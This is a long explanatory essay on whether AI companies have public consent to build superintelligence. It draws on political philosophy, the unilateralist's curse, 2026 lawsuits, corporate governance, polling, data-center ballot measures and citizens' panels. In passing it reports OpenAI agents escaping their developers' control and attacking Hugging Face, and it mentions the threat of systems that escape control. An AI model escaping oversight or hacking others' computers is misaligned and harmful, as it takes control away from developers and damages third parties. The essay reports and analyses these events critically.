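Lovely is describing domination, the same wrong that Maheshwari and Nyholm saw in the Arizona car tests. Philip Pettit, whose theory they borrowed, worries about domination by private parties, such as employers, husbands and companies, and by a state that its citizens don't control. A state should protect people from private masters while staying under its citizens' control. An executive who could impose a risk of extinction on everyone, and whom nobody could stop, would be an extreme example of a private master.

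A defender of the companies can reply that Congress does have that power, since it could pass a ban next month. This is a fair point, but Congress can stop only what it learns about in time. According to Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, even OpenAI took days to discover that its agents had escaped in July and attacked Hugging Face. People outside the United States also have no influence over Congress, so its power to intervene doesn't make the companies answerable to them.

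In a related argument, the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson says in *Private Government* (2017) that government exists wherever some people can give others orders and punish them for disobeying, so an employer runs a government as much as a mayor does. A government is private when it can treat its decisions as none of its subjects' business. Her examples are American employers who regulate what their workers say online or when they may use the bathroom. To the reply that workers can quit, she answers that Mussolini was still a dictator even though Italians could emigrate.

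Anderson's idea doesn't transfer perfectly to AI companies. Anthropic can't give orders to a farmer in Malawi or punish him, so it doesn't govern him in her sense. But it can treat its decision to build superintelligence as none of his business, even though the decision might lead to his death and he can't escape the risk by moving to another country. If the company's system later ran the economy or the police, the company would govern him in the full sense. Anderson's book is therefore most useful for describing what the companies might become, while Pettit's account already applies to the risk they impose.

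### When each company judges for itself

Leaving the decision to each company would be dangerous even if all of them were honest and careful. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016), Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg consider groups in which any member can act alone in a way that affects everyone. Even if all the members want what is best, someone is likely to act when nobody should, because one member's misjudgment is enough.

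Suppose a superintelligence built with present methods would be a disaster, and five companies each study the question. Each has a 20% chance of wrongly concluding that it is safe, independently of the others. The chance that all five get it right is 0.8^5, or about 33%, which leaves a 67% chance that at least one goes ahead. With two companies the chance would be 36%, and with ten it would be 89%. To keep the risk below 5% with five companies, each could have at most about a 1% chance of being wrong.

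The rule for deciding matters as much as how good the companies' judgment is. The table assumes the same five companies and adds a 20% chance that each would wrongly judge a safe system to be dangerous.

| Who must judge it safe before anyone builds | Chance of building a dangerous system | Chance of blocking a safe one |
|---|---|---|
| Any one company | 67% | 0.03% |
| At least three of the five | 5.8% | 5.8% |
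| All five | 0.03% | 67% |

A veto for everyone therefore has a curse of its own, which is one reason to reject it. Majority rule does well on both counts in this example. Bostrom and his co-authors recommend that people in this position defer to the group in some way, for instance by doing what a majority would choose. If a mistaken delay can be corrected later but extinction can't, the group should use a rule more cautious than simple majority.

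The 67% depends on the companies making their mistakes independently, and they probably don't. Their researchers read the same papers, use similar methods and move from one company to another. If the companies were always right or wrong together, the chance that one of them built the dangerous system would be only 20%. But majority rule would not lower that chance, because the opinions of the other four would add nothing. A panel of people from outside the industry might make different mistakes, which is an argument for involving them even if they know less.

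Competition has the opposite effect, because a company that expects a rival to build the system anyway has less reason to hold back. OpenAI says it often makes safety decisions without knowing whether other developers have comparable standards, and that its pause in September put it at a real competitive disadvantage. Something similar happened in 1939, when Leo Szilard asked fellow physicists not to publish their measurements of the neutrons that uranium releases when it splits, because he feared Germany would use them to make a bomb. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris published anyway, and the others then had little reason to keep their own results secret.

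The companies could escape the curse by agreeing to hold back together, but that might be illegal. On September 18, 2026, four users of AI products sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in San Francisco. They claimed that Amodei's September 12 essay was an offer to slow down, and that his rivals accepted it by praising it in public. According to Legal 500's *Demandados por querer ir más despacio* (2026), the law firm Vinson & Elkins thinks that joint safety testing is lawful, but that an agreement between competitors to produce less comes close to the core of what antitrust law prohibits. If so, the companies need a government to make the decision. Even if it were legal, an agreement among five executives would reduce the danger without giving anyone else a say.

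### Doing what the law allows

The companies' simplest defense is that they are free to do whatever the law doesn't forbid. This is a good principle. Inventors didn't need permission to sell bicycles or personal computers, and a company that had to satisfy an unwritten rule of public consent would never know whether it had complied.

But the principle protects people from punishment for breaking rules that didn't exist. It doesn't show that they acted rightly. West German law did not require Grünenthal to test thalidomide on pregnant animals before it began selling the drug in 1957, and about 10,000 children were born with severe injuries. Legislators write rules after seeing what goes wrong, and they may have no chance to do that with superintelligence.

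Some people also say the law doesn't allow companies to make this decision on their own. On November 12, 2026, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco Superior Court. The plaintiffs are Public Citizen, Heat Initiative, the Irreplaceable Education Fund and the Alliance for Secure AI, which had considered the Sanders bill not measured enough. Their lead lawyer is Matthew Platkin, who was attorney general of New Jersey until January.

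The nonprofits' case rests on California's Unfair Competition Law, which bans any "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practice, so a plaintiff can base a claim on a company's violation of another law or public policy. *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone* (Athrappully, 2026) reports that the nonprofits rely on California's policies of promoting safe frontier AI, preventing public nuisances and protecting computers from unauthorized access. They also cite a state law that bars developers from defending themselves by saying that their AI caused the harm autonomously. *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) lists five practices that the plaintiffs call unlawful. One is developing AGI or superintelligence at all. Another is AI self-improvement, and the other three are deploying systems that pose catastrophic risks, hack other people's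 computers or can escape their developers' control.

The plaintiffs want two orders from the judge, according to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026). One would stop the companies from developing or deploying any system more capable than the best they had on the day of the complaint. The other would stop them from letting AI systems autonomously do or direct research into more capable ones.

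Their lawyers face several obstacles. To sue under this law, a private plaintiff must have lost money or property because of the practice. The nonprofits say that they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the threat, as Associated Press' *Advocacy Groups Sue AI Giants to Freeze New Models* (2026) reports. California's supreme court accepted that kind of loss in a 2023 case about a medical association, so the claim has some chance. A judge may also decline to decide a case that would require making complex economic policy, and freezing the most advanced work of five of the world's richest companies sounds like such a case. The incidents so far are mostly break-ins, which a judge could address with a much narrower order.

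Bot Mutiny, a site that reports on AI incidents, found no ruling and no response from any defendant by November 13.

The nonprofits object that no industry has the right to regulate itself when its products could kill everyone, which is a complaint about legitimacy. If they won, the decision would move from the boards of five companies to a court, where the companies' critics could present evidence and the judge would have to give reasons that a higher court could review. Pettit would count that as an improvement, although the public wouldn't get a vote. It would still be odd for one county's court to settle the future of superintelligence under a consumer law, and the order wouldn't bind developers in China.

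### Permission from elected governments

Companies can also argue that the public's representatives have already decided. They can cite two of Donald Trump's acts in 2026, Executive Order 14409 and the White House accord of September 29, which OpenAI and Anthropic signed. He won an election and could have restrained the companies. Instead he has encouraged them to police themselves, though the Associated Press reports that he has also expressed openness to more guardrails.

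Neither act is much like a public authorization. An executive order is a president's instruction to his own officials, which doesn't need a vote in Congress. A later president can revoke it, as Trump revoked Joe Biden's order on AI safety on his first day back in office. In the accord, the companies promised to commission outside safety checks and to track risks as they train and deploy their models, but according to EconoTimes it sets no mandatory timeline or penalties. Nobody asked Congress or the voters whether the companies should build superintelligence at all.

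The better example for the companies is SB 53, a law that California's legislature passed in 2025. It requires the largest developers to publish plans for managing catastrophic risk and to report serious safety incidents, but it doesn't require them to get a license. Elected legislators considered the possibility of catastrophe and chose to require disclosure. That comes close to democratic permission for the kind of AI that existed in 2025. It is much weaker as permission for superintelligence, which the legislators weren't voting on, and they couldn't have given permission for anyone outside California.

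Other elected officials have since gone to court. In September 2026 Florida's attorney general asked a judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*. In October eight states sued OpenAI to stop it from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that the models share human values. On November 16 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI for public nuisance and unfair competition. He doesn't have to show that he lost money, so his case avoids one of the nonprofits' main difficulties.

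Bonta's suit also shows how hard it is for an elected official to supervise these companies. His office had investigated the attack on Hugging Face and subpoenaed OpenAI. Bonta alleges in his complaint that OpenAI replied with mostly public information, "self-serving blog posts" and a few dozen redacted messages. According to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026), OpenAI says it has been transparent and is being singled out for a problem that every major developer has found. If Bonta is right about the subpoena, the government's inaction before the lawsuit was hardly informed consent.

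### Voting with money

Townhall's column argues that elections are the wrong test, so it is right that nobody elected Amodei or Altman. It argues that competition checks power in the private sector, where customers reward the products they like. It adds that people don't foresee inventions well, and that a frightened public would vote most of them down. On this view, AI is already "being driven democratically" because people keep buying it, whatever they tell pollsters.

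Much of this is true of ordinary products. A referendum on the smartphone in 2006 would have been silly. The column also sensibly distinguishes legitimacy from competence. A vote can make a decision legitimate without making it a good one, and an economy depends on competence.

But markets respond to the wishes of people who buy something, in proportion to what they spend. The Malawian farmer buys nothing from OpenAI, so his wish not to die has no effect on its revenue. Economists call a harm to someone outside a transaction an externality, and most of them accept that governments should deal with large ones, as they do with pollution. Customers aren't choosing superintelligence either. A woman may pay $20 a month for help with her emails, but the company decides how much of that money goes into building a successor. If she cancels, she loses the help and still faces the same risk.

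Insurance is one of the ways markets restrain reckless companies. A factory that is likely to burn down pays a higher premium, and one that nobody will insure may have to close. In a filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic told investors that a catastrophic AI incident could do so much harm that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover it, as the nonprofits point out in their complaint. This is an admission that insurance may not restrain AI companies in the same way.

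A Townhall column accepts that democracy belongs "where consent matters most", in deciding who holds power and how far it reaches. A company that owned a superintelligence might hold more power than any government, so by the column's own standard, voters should decide whether a company may build one.

Buying shares in an AI company would not give the public an equal say in its decisions. Anthropic listed its stock in November 2026, and *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company expects to keep about $117 billion from the offering and a concurrent private sale. But *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that buying shares or paying for a subscription leaves largely the same people making the decisions. Even if shareholders did control the company, only people with savings would have a vote.

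### Have a billion users already agreed?

More than a billion people use AI chatbots every week. The companies that make them can claim these users' tacit consent, as a barber can when a man sits down in his chair.

John Locke's *Second Treatise of Government* (1689) argues that people must obey a government they never explicitly agreed to because anyone who enjoys any part of its territory consents tacitly, even by "travelling freely on the highway". The most famous reply is still David Hume's "Of the Original Contract" (1748). Hume argues that a poor peasant who knows no foreign language and lives from day to day on small wages has no free choice to leave his country. He compares the peasant to a man who was carried aboard a ship asleep and is said to consent to the captain's authority by staying, though he could leave only by jumping into the ocean and drowning.

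Hume's objection has less force against the claim that users consent to ChatGPT, because a person can avoid ChatGPT more easily than Hume's peasant could leave Scotland. Users do consent to the terms of service and the risk of bad advice, among other things, though some have little choice because their employers require them to use AI. But superintelligence is much more like Hume's ship, because people who object to it can't opt out, including the roughly seven billion who don't use a chatbot in a given week.

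In *Moral Principles and Political Obligations* (1979), the philosopher A. John Simmons explains when silence or inaction expresses consent. His example is a chairman who announces that the next meeting will be on Tuesday instead of Thursday and asks for objections. If nobody speaks, everyone has agreed. Simmons gives five conditions. People must know that the situation calls for their consent, and they must have a definite and reasonable period in which to object. It must be clear when that period ends. Objecting must be reasonably easy, and its consequences must not be extremely harmful to the objector.

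Opening a chatbot meets the last two conditions well enough, because a person can easily decline to use one. It fails the others if the question is superintelligence. No company tells its users that using a chatbot counts as consent to building superintelligence. Nobody has announced a period for objections or when it ends, and closing an account isn't a recognized way to object to the company's research. Locke's theory doesn't help the companies either. He held that tacit consent binds a person only while he enjoys the territory, and that he may give up his land and leave. A user who closes her account would still have to live with any superintelligence the company later switched on.

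The journalist Sigal Samuel responded to this defense in a 2024 Vox essay about whether companies trying to build "god" should first get our permission. She argued that using ChatGPT isn't the same as agreeing to AGI. A defender could reply that by late 2026 anyone who followed the news had heard executives talk about extinction, so people who kept paying did so knowingly. That may make a well-informed subscriber partly responsible for the result, but it doesn't make her a representative of everyone else. She may also have decided, correctly, that canceling one subscription would change nothing.

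### A foundation and a trust

OpenAI and Anthropic can also say that they aren't ordinary companies, because each has put a body with a public mission above its investors.

OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and in October 2025 it finished turning its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that may also pursue a social purpose. According to Pritchard's *Who Owns ChatGPT?* (2026), the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation holds 26% and Microsoft 27%, but only the foundation appoints the board. The attorneys general of California and Delaware negotiated the terms, which include a safety committee at the foundation that can halt the release of a model.

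On paper that is real control, but the precedent is discouraging. In November 2023 OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Altman, nearly all the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, and he was back within five days, while most of the directors who had dismissed him left. A board with the legal right to overrule an executive can still be unable to do so if employees and investors side with him. Bonta, who had helped negotiate the new arrangement, sued both the company and the foundation a year later.

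The foundation's interests in OpenAI were worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, and it gave away about $41 million in grants that year, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). The grants came to about 0.025% of its holdings. The restructuring had only just finished, so the foundation may give much more in the future. But larger grants would only share the gains with people and still wouldn't give them a say in the risk.

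Anthropic's structure is more elaborate. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust holds a single special share that lets it elect and remove four of the seven directors. According to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the trustees have no financial interest in the company and are meant to balance the public's interests with the stockholders'. The seven founders hold another special share, with 50.1% of the votes on general matters, including the election of the other three directors. Everyone who bought stock shares the remaining 49.9% (Financial Express, *Anthropic IPO*). The trust can't fire Amodei directly, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*, but it can replace a majority of the board, which can fire him.

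The company also has some power over the trust. For one of the trust's four seats, the board's nominating committee can reject the trustees' choice and let employees vote on it, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), citing a TechCrunch report. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and Dario's sister, sits on that committee. Nasdaq would normally require the committee's members to be independent, but KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* notes that Anthropic is exempt because the trust's power makes it a "controlled company".

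This arrangement might well make Anthropic more careful, because trustees who earn nothing from the share price can reject a profitable but reckless launch. Their independence is valuable, as it arguably is for central bank officials, who make unpopular decisions without facing voters. But a legislature creates a central bank and can rewrite its mandate, and elected politicians appoint its leaders. Anthropic's trustees choose their own successors, and the agreement that governs them isn't public, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026). If the trustees approved superintelligence, the public couldn't replace them or read the rules they had followed.

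The public also could not enforce Anthropic's mission in court. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation under Delaware law, so its directors must consider the interests of everyone its conduct materially affects. But this requirement does not create a duty to those people, and only shareholders with a large enough stake, such as a fund that owns 2% of the stock, can sue to enforce it.

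## What does the public want, and does a poll or an election count as consent?

Even if using a chatbot does not show agreement, pollsters can ask people what they want, and they have done so often since 2023, mostly in the United States. Most Americans want AI to develop more slowly or under tighter control, but the share who say they want a halt depends a good deal on who asks and how.

### Campaign polls and other polls

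The best-known figures come from the Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025). The institute surveyed 2,000 American adults between September 29 and October 5, 2025, after giving them a short description of terms such as "superhuman AI". 64% of respondents thought that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it, and 5% wanted it developed "as quickly as possible".

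The 64% combines two groups with different views. According to Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope's AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*, 30% said never and 34% said only after confirmation that people could control superintelligence and make it safe. (The institute is a donor to Transformer's publisher.) Another 31% chose neither these answers nor the fastest option. Hardin quotes Max Tegmark, the institute's president, as saying at the launch that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence", which counts that 31% as opponents.

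The 30% are refusing superintelligence, but many of the 34% might agree to it if scientists vouched for it. When the institute asked who should determine the course of advanced AI, international scientific organizations came first and national government agencies a close second. This suggests that many people who dislike what the companies are doing would be content to leave the decision to experts.

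The table lists polls from campaigning groups first, then polls from others. Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (2026) covers a survey by Data for Progress, a progressive polling group. Demand Progress' *Multiple Polls Show Americans Support Government AI Rules* (2025) comes from an organization that lobbies for AI regulation. Politico commissioned its poll from Public First, a London firm, and Blaze Media's *Poll* (2026) gives the details. Blue Rose Research (2026), a Democratic firm, asked about many aspects of AI. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Topline* (2026) comes from the University of Pennsylvania.

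| Poll | Date and sample | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute | Sept.–Oct. 2025, 2,000 adults | 64% want an immediate pause on advanced AI until it is proven safe |
| Demand Progress | Sept. 2025, 1,700 registered voters | 57% want more government oversight, even if AI progress slows |
| Data for Progress | Sept. 2026, over 1,300 likely voters | 68% support the Sanders–Casar bill, 25% oppose it |
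| Politico | Sept. 2026, 2,064 adults | 48% favor a pause, 31% continued development, 22% don't know |
| Blue Rose Research | March 2026, 6,594 people | 57% say AI is moving too fast, 26% at the right pace, 2% too slowly |
| Annenberg | Feb.–March 2026, 1,330 adults | 65% say government has regulated AI too little, 26% about right, 8% too much |

Support for a pause is 16 to 20 points higher in the campaign polls than in Politico's, though supporters outnumber opponents in all of them. Wording probably explains part of the gap, since a pause "until it is proven safe" is easier to favor than one with no stated end. Data for Progress also asked about the Sanders–Casar bill before its sponsors narrowed the definition of superintelligence.

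Among polls by organizations that aren't campaigning on the issue, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) comes closest to giving a public verdict. YouGov interviewed 2,051 adults for it on September 16–18, 2026, just after several Anthropic employees had warned that AI could kill everyone. Most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and most wanted development to slow down, but very few wanted to stop it completely. Most also thought that the United States must develop AI faster than China. Both can happen only if China slows down too, and respondents didn't have to choose between them.

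### Outside the United States

Polls about superintelligence are much scarcer in the rest of the world. In a January 2025 YouGov poll of more than 2,000 British adults for the campaign group Control AI, 60% favored outlawing "smarter-than-human" AI. Other surveys ask about AI in general, and the answers vary widely between countries. Pew Research Center found in 2025 that half of Americans were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI, compared with 16% of South Koreans. In a 2024 Ipsos survey, 83% of Chinese respondents but 39% of Americans thought AI products had more benefits than drawbacks.

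These figures show how little anyone can conclude about humanity from a sample of Americans. People in China might still vote against building superintelligence, since someone can like AI products without wanting superintelligence.

### What polls can get wrong

In 2023 Rethink Priorities tested how much the wording of a question affects support for a pause on AI research. YouGov had asked about a pause in several ways and found 58% to 61% in favor and 19% to 23% against. Rethink Priorities used wording it considered more neutral and estimated 51% in favor and 25% against. The change of wording lowered support by seven to ten points, leaving a bare majority in favor, but opponents were a minority under every wording.

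People also answer questions they have never thought about. In the late 1970s, researchers asked residents of Cincinnati about the Public Affairs Act of 1975, which didn't exist, and about a third gave an opinion. In an older poll that the Future of Life Institute discusses, 21% of respondents had heard nothing about AI and another 27% not much. Far more people had heard of AI by 2026, but someone who answers a question about superintelligence after reading a two-sentence description is still forming an opinion on the spot. The best evidence that learning more wouldn't simply reverse such answers is the institute's finding, in the 2025 survey, that respondents who knew more about AI wanted tighter safeguards.

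Public opinion can also change quickly. Emerson College Polling's *Opposition to data centers growing* (2026) found that opposition to data centers rose from 42% to 63% between December 2025 and July 2026. Support fell only six points, so most of the change came from people who had not taken a side. A similar shift could happen in the other direction if an AI company announced a cure for Alzheimer's disease.

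Support for AI safety measures sometimes falls when a poll question mentions a tradeoff. In Demand Progress's poll, 79% wanted companies to prove that their systems were safe before releasing them, but only 57% wanted more oversight even if it slowed progress. The two questions asked about different policies, so the 22-point gap isn't a clean measure of the effect. Demand Progress's *Instead of Listening to Americans* (2025) also cites a Gallup poll in which 80% wanted the government to prioritize AI safety even if development slowed. Respondents may not see a slower industry as much of a sacrifice. Nobody in these polls had to choose between a pause and their own medical treatment or their pension fund's shares.

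Some poll answers that seem contradictory are compatible. Public Citizen's *AI Polling Memo* (2026) cites an Ipsos poll from March in which 66% agreed that AI needs to slow down and 76% felt that people need to keep up with it. At least 42% must have agreed with both. A bookkeeper who dreads AI may take a course in it for that reason.

Agreement also falls as questions become more specific. In the Annenberg survey, only 1% were unsure whether the government had done enough about AI, but 33% were unsure whether Washington or the states should take the lead. *Toward Representative AI Governance* (Rose, 2026) finds the same pattern across the polls. Most people want action, but few agree on what should come first or who should be responsible.

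### What voters decided in November 2026

In the midterm elections of November 3, 2026, Democrats won both houses of Congress, and AI played a larger part than in any earlier American election. In Ohio, Sherrod Brown beat Senator Jon Husted after calling him "the face of data centers". In an NBC exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote for the House. But the issue ranked last of five, behind government corruption at 90% and the cost of living at 89%, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Midterm Voters Sent Data Centers a Message* (2026). The poll also combined AI and data centers in one item, so we can't tell how many of the 56% were thinking about their electricity bills rather than AI itself.

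Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026), by a group of survey researchers, offers better evidence that the issue affected votes. In their August survey of 1,000 adults, opponents of data centers were more likely to favor Democrats even after the researchers controlled for party, ideology and demographics. This is still only a correlation, and CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that most Republicans also opposed a new data center in their area but still voted overwhelmingly for Republicans.

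Voters had little chance to choose a policy on superintelligence. In Texas, Governor Greg Abbott had already promised to stop issuing permits for data centers, and his opponent, Gina Hinojosa, promised a moratorium (Nazzaro and Frazin, *Voters fiercely reject data centers*). Hinojosa won, but Texans who wanted more data centers had no obvious candidate. Candidates from both parties backed pauses on data centers elsewhere too. But several possible 2028 Democratic presidential candidates avoided Sanders's proposal to pause AI itself, according to Axios' *2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI* (2026).

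### Forty-six measures out of 47

Local votes on data centers were much more one-sided, though news reports disagree about the numbers. The National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) has the best count for November 3, with 41 measures in 10 states. Voters favored new limits or requirements in 40 of them. They had also favored limits in all six measures decided earlier in the year, according to Common Dreams' *Voters in 10 States Can Block AI Data Centers in Their Communities* (2026). The combined total, 46 of 47, matches the Ballotpedia figure cited in Chen's *Election results 2026* (2026).

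Sanders had the right numbers in his December speech, but they refer to measures, not communities, and some places voted on more than one. The lower figure of 33 out of 45 comes from a tracker's partial count in the early hours of November 4. At that point six more restrictions were leading and five places had reported no results, according to Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms*. Other trackers list 44 or 46 measures because they use different criteria for what to include.

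The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, a town of fewer than a thousand people, where voters rejected a rule requiring public hearings before the town approved large industrial projects. *Midterm rout for data centers* (Mother Jones, 2026) reports that 77% of voters across all the measures chose restrictions. It also quotes an estimate by Data Center Resistance, an opposition group, that the industry and its allies outspent local campaigns by about 100 to 1. Even if the real ratio was much lower, these voters heard the other side's case and rejected it, so their opinions were firmer than those people give to pollsters.

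### Why a data center is not superintelligence

In research reported in Talking Points Memo, people explained in their own words why they opposed a local data center. Environmental damage came up in 28% of the answers, quality of life in 15% and utility costs in 10%. Only 13% expressed a broad distrust of AI or its industry. In Ohio, residents told reporters about electricity bills, noise, water and officials' secrecy about the projects, according to WVXU's *Here's how every data center-related ballot measure fared in Ohio* (2026).

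The measures wouldn't have let anyone vote against superintelligence. Many applied only to facilities that draw more than 25 megawatts, and some lasted only 180 days. Projects that already had permits will mostly go ahead. An analyst quoted in CNA's *AI data center boom faces backlash at US ballot box* (2026) expected developers to move projects elsewhere, and the capacity under construction nationwide grew by 48% in the first half of 2026 despite local opposition. A resident of Trenton, Ohio, who feared extinction could vote to keep the servers out of town, but the company could train the same model in another state.

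Landes (2026) concludes in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* that a vote on data centers is a decision about permits and costs, and that treating it as support for a ban on superintelligence misrepresents both the vote and the ban. That is mostly right, but the two subjects are related. CBS found that voters who expect AI to do more harm than good tend to oppose data centers, while those who expect it to help society are more open to them.

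Some of the measures also resemble the argument from consent in structure. Residents of Grove City, Ohio, decided to require voter approval for large developments. Data centers aren't banned there, but nobody may build a big one until voters agree to it. Advocates of public consent want the same rule for superintelligence.

The same caution applies in the other direction. If Trenton had welcomed its data center by 80% to 20%, its residents would have agreed to a building, some jobs and some noise, and an AI company could not have claimed that they had accepted a risk of extinction.

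### Is consent absent, and could a poll show that it is present?

The claim that the public has not consented doesn't really depend on polls, because nobody has asked people for permission. The polls do show that, at least in the United States, people would not be certain to agree if asked. Politico's poll is the least favorable to a pause of those in the table, yet even if everyone who answered "don't know" supported continued development, the total would be only 53%. That would not be strong public buy-in on any ordinary reading, and the question was about more advanced models, not superintelligence.

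A third of the Future of Life Institute's American sample would accept superintelligence once it was safe, so the polls don't show that Americans have refused it for good. For most other countries there isn't enough evidence to say what people want. The evidence therefore supports saying that humanity hasn't agreed to superintelligence, but not that humanity rejects it.

It would be much harder for a poll to show that consent is present. Suppose OpenAI published a survey in 2028 in which 70% of Americans wanted superintelligence. Respondents would not have known that anyone would treat their answers as permission, and that knowledge is one of Simmons's conditions for consent. Their answers also could not bind the 340 million people who were not polled. A different wording might have produced 60%, and a bad accident the following month might have produced 40%. A company could also commission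 five polls and publish only the most favorable one.

A long series of independent polls, in many countries, with the dangers and costs spelled out, would be better evidence. If support stayed high for years, it would be reasonable to say that the public had bought in. But supporting the project is different from authorizing it. A mayor with 80% approval still has to stand for reelection. Favorable polls would be a good reason to hold a vote on superintelligence, but they couldn't replace it.

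Elections, unlike polls, authorize people to govern. The Congress elected in November 2026 has the right to ban superintelligence or license it within American law, whatever its members said about data centers. But that right comes from winning office, so if Congress licensed superintelligence in 2027, its members could not truthfully say that Americans had agreed to it in November, because it wasn't on the ballot.

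## What happened when citizens' panels were asked to assess new technologies?

People who answer a poll question about superintelligence may have thought about it for only a minute. Another way to find out what the public wants is to give a few people several days, briefing papers and a chance to question experts. Governments, museums and campaigners have done this with new technologies since the 1980s. Participatory technology assessment is the general name for procedures in which lay citizens judge a technology before or during its introduction. Many of them use a mini-public, a small group picked by the organizers, ideally by lot, to hear evidence, deliberate and make recommendations.

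Ordinary people turned out to handle technical questions quite well. But outside Denmark, governments rarely changed a decision because of what they said.

### From experts to citizens

In 1972 Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) to advise its members on the likely effects of new technologies. OTA staff wrote reports for congressional committees with help from panels of technical experts and interest groups. Guston (1998), in *Evaluating the Impact of the First U.S. Citizens' Panel*, notes that OTA sometimes tried to involve the lay public but never managed to do so regularly.

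Republicans won both houses of Congress in 1994 and set out to cut spending, including Congress's own. OTA cost about $22 million a year. House Republicans called it wasteful and hostile to their party, and critics complained that its reports came too late to be useful. Some had resented the office since 1984, when it published a paper that dismissed the hope of a near-perfect defense against Soviet missiles. Congress ended OTA's funding, and the office closed in 1995.

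Richard Sclove, who ran the Loka Institute, a nonprofit that promotes public participation in science, thought OTA might have lacked the supporters it needed in 1995 because it had neglected ordinary citizens. Denmark's experience counts against this, since its technology board involved citizens for a quarter of a century and still lost its funding.

Several European parliaments set up their own versions of OTA. Denmark also borrowed a format from the US National Institutes of Health, which in 1977 began convening panels of medical experts to settle disputes, starting with one about breast cancer screening. The Danes put laypeople on the panel instead and called the result a consensus conference.

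### A consensus conference, step by step

Organizers start preparing a consensus conference several months before parliament has to deal with an issue, according to the encyclopedia entry *Consensus Conferences*. They appoint a committee, which defines the subject, oversees the choice of panel members and draws up a list of experts for the panel to choose from (Marris and Joly, 1999, *Between Consensus and Citizens*).

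A panel has 12 to 16 members. Early European organizers advertised for volunteers, but Participedia, an online collection of cases of public participation, describes the Danish panels as chosen by lot. A lottery is fairer, but people can still decline if they don't want to give up several weekends, so neither method produces a true cross-section of the country.

The panel spends two weekends preparing. Members get to know one another and read an introduction to the subject. A journalist usually writes the introduction, and experts and commentators check that it covers a range of views, according to newDemocracy's *Consensus Conferences*. Members then write the questions they want answered and choose experts to answer them, whereas survey respondents can only answer what the pollster asks.

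The conference itself lasts about four days, and anyone may attend the public sessions. Experts speak and take questions for two days. The panel then withdraws for about 24 hours to write its report, which includes only what the members can agree on. Perko (2025) notes in *The Danish Consensus Conference*, a critical evaluation of the Danish model, that consensus here doesn't mean a majority vote or a negotiated deal. In 1993 the Danes held a conference about infertility in the parliament building, with 13 panel members.

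This rule protects members in a minority, since the others can't outvote them. It can also make a report vague, because the easiest way to deal with a sentence that divides the panel is to delete it.

Finally, the panel presents its report to the press and sends it to parliament. *Lay Citizen Deliberations* (Hendriks, 2005) describes such reports as one source of advice among several. Parliament doesn't have to follow the recommendations or explain why it hasn't.

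### The rise and fall of the Danish Board of Technology

Denmark's parliament set up its Board of Technology in 1986 as a temporary body and replaced it with a permanent one in 1995. Under the 1995 act, the Board chose its own subjects and methods, with a preference for methods that involved members of the public directly. Members of parliament couldn't sit on its governing board. The Board's purpose was to inform public debate as well as to help parliament, according to EPTA's *Comparative Table of Parliamentary TA Institutions*. (EPTA is a network of European bodies that do this kind of work.)

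Marris and Joly count 18 consensus conferences in Denmark by 1999, and some seem to have made a difference. After the first, in 1987, on gene technology in industry and agriculture, parliament decided not to fund animal gene technology in a research program. Guston reports that Simon Joss, who evaluated the conferences, traced legislation to the 1989 one on the human genome and found that the panels had influenced debates in parliament and within parties.

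It is hard to know what parliament would have done without the panels. Politicians who already disliked animal gene technology may have welcomed a report that supported them. Even so, people who were neither scientists nor lobbyists had an influence they would otherwise have lacked.

On November 15, 2011, all eight parties in parliament agreed to add 300 million kroner to the national research reserve, funded partly by ending the Board's grant. Ministeriet for Forskning, Innovation og Videregående Uddannelser's *Forslag til Lov om ophævelse af lov om Teknologirådet* (2012), the bill to abolish the Board, puts the grant at 10.5 million kroner a year, or about $2 million. Ending the grant covered about 3.5% of the increase.

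The next day, members of the Board's council of representatives wrote to parliament that they found the decision shocking, according to the *Oversigt over henvendelser til Folketinget* (2012), a list of letters to parliament. Two days later, EPTA (2011) told members of parliament in an open letter that many countries looked to Denmark for inspiration.

Morten Østergaard, the minister responsible, replied in the ministry's *Svar på L 79* (2012) that the closure was no criticism of the Board's work and that the parties had decided to give priority to research. EPTA's table suggests a further reason. Danish politics had split into two blocs over the previous ten years, and parties on opposite sides talked and worked together less. Politicians who vote with their bloc whatever the evidence have little use for an independent assessment. Members of parliament had also asked the Board for far fewer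 hearings.

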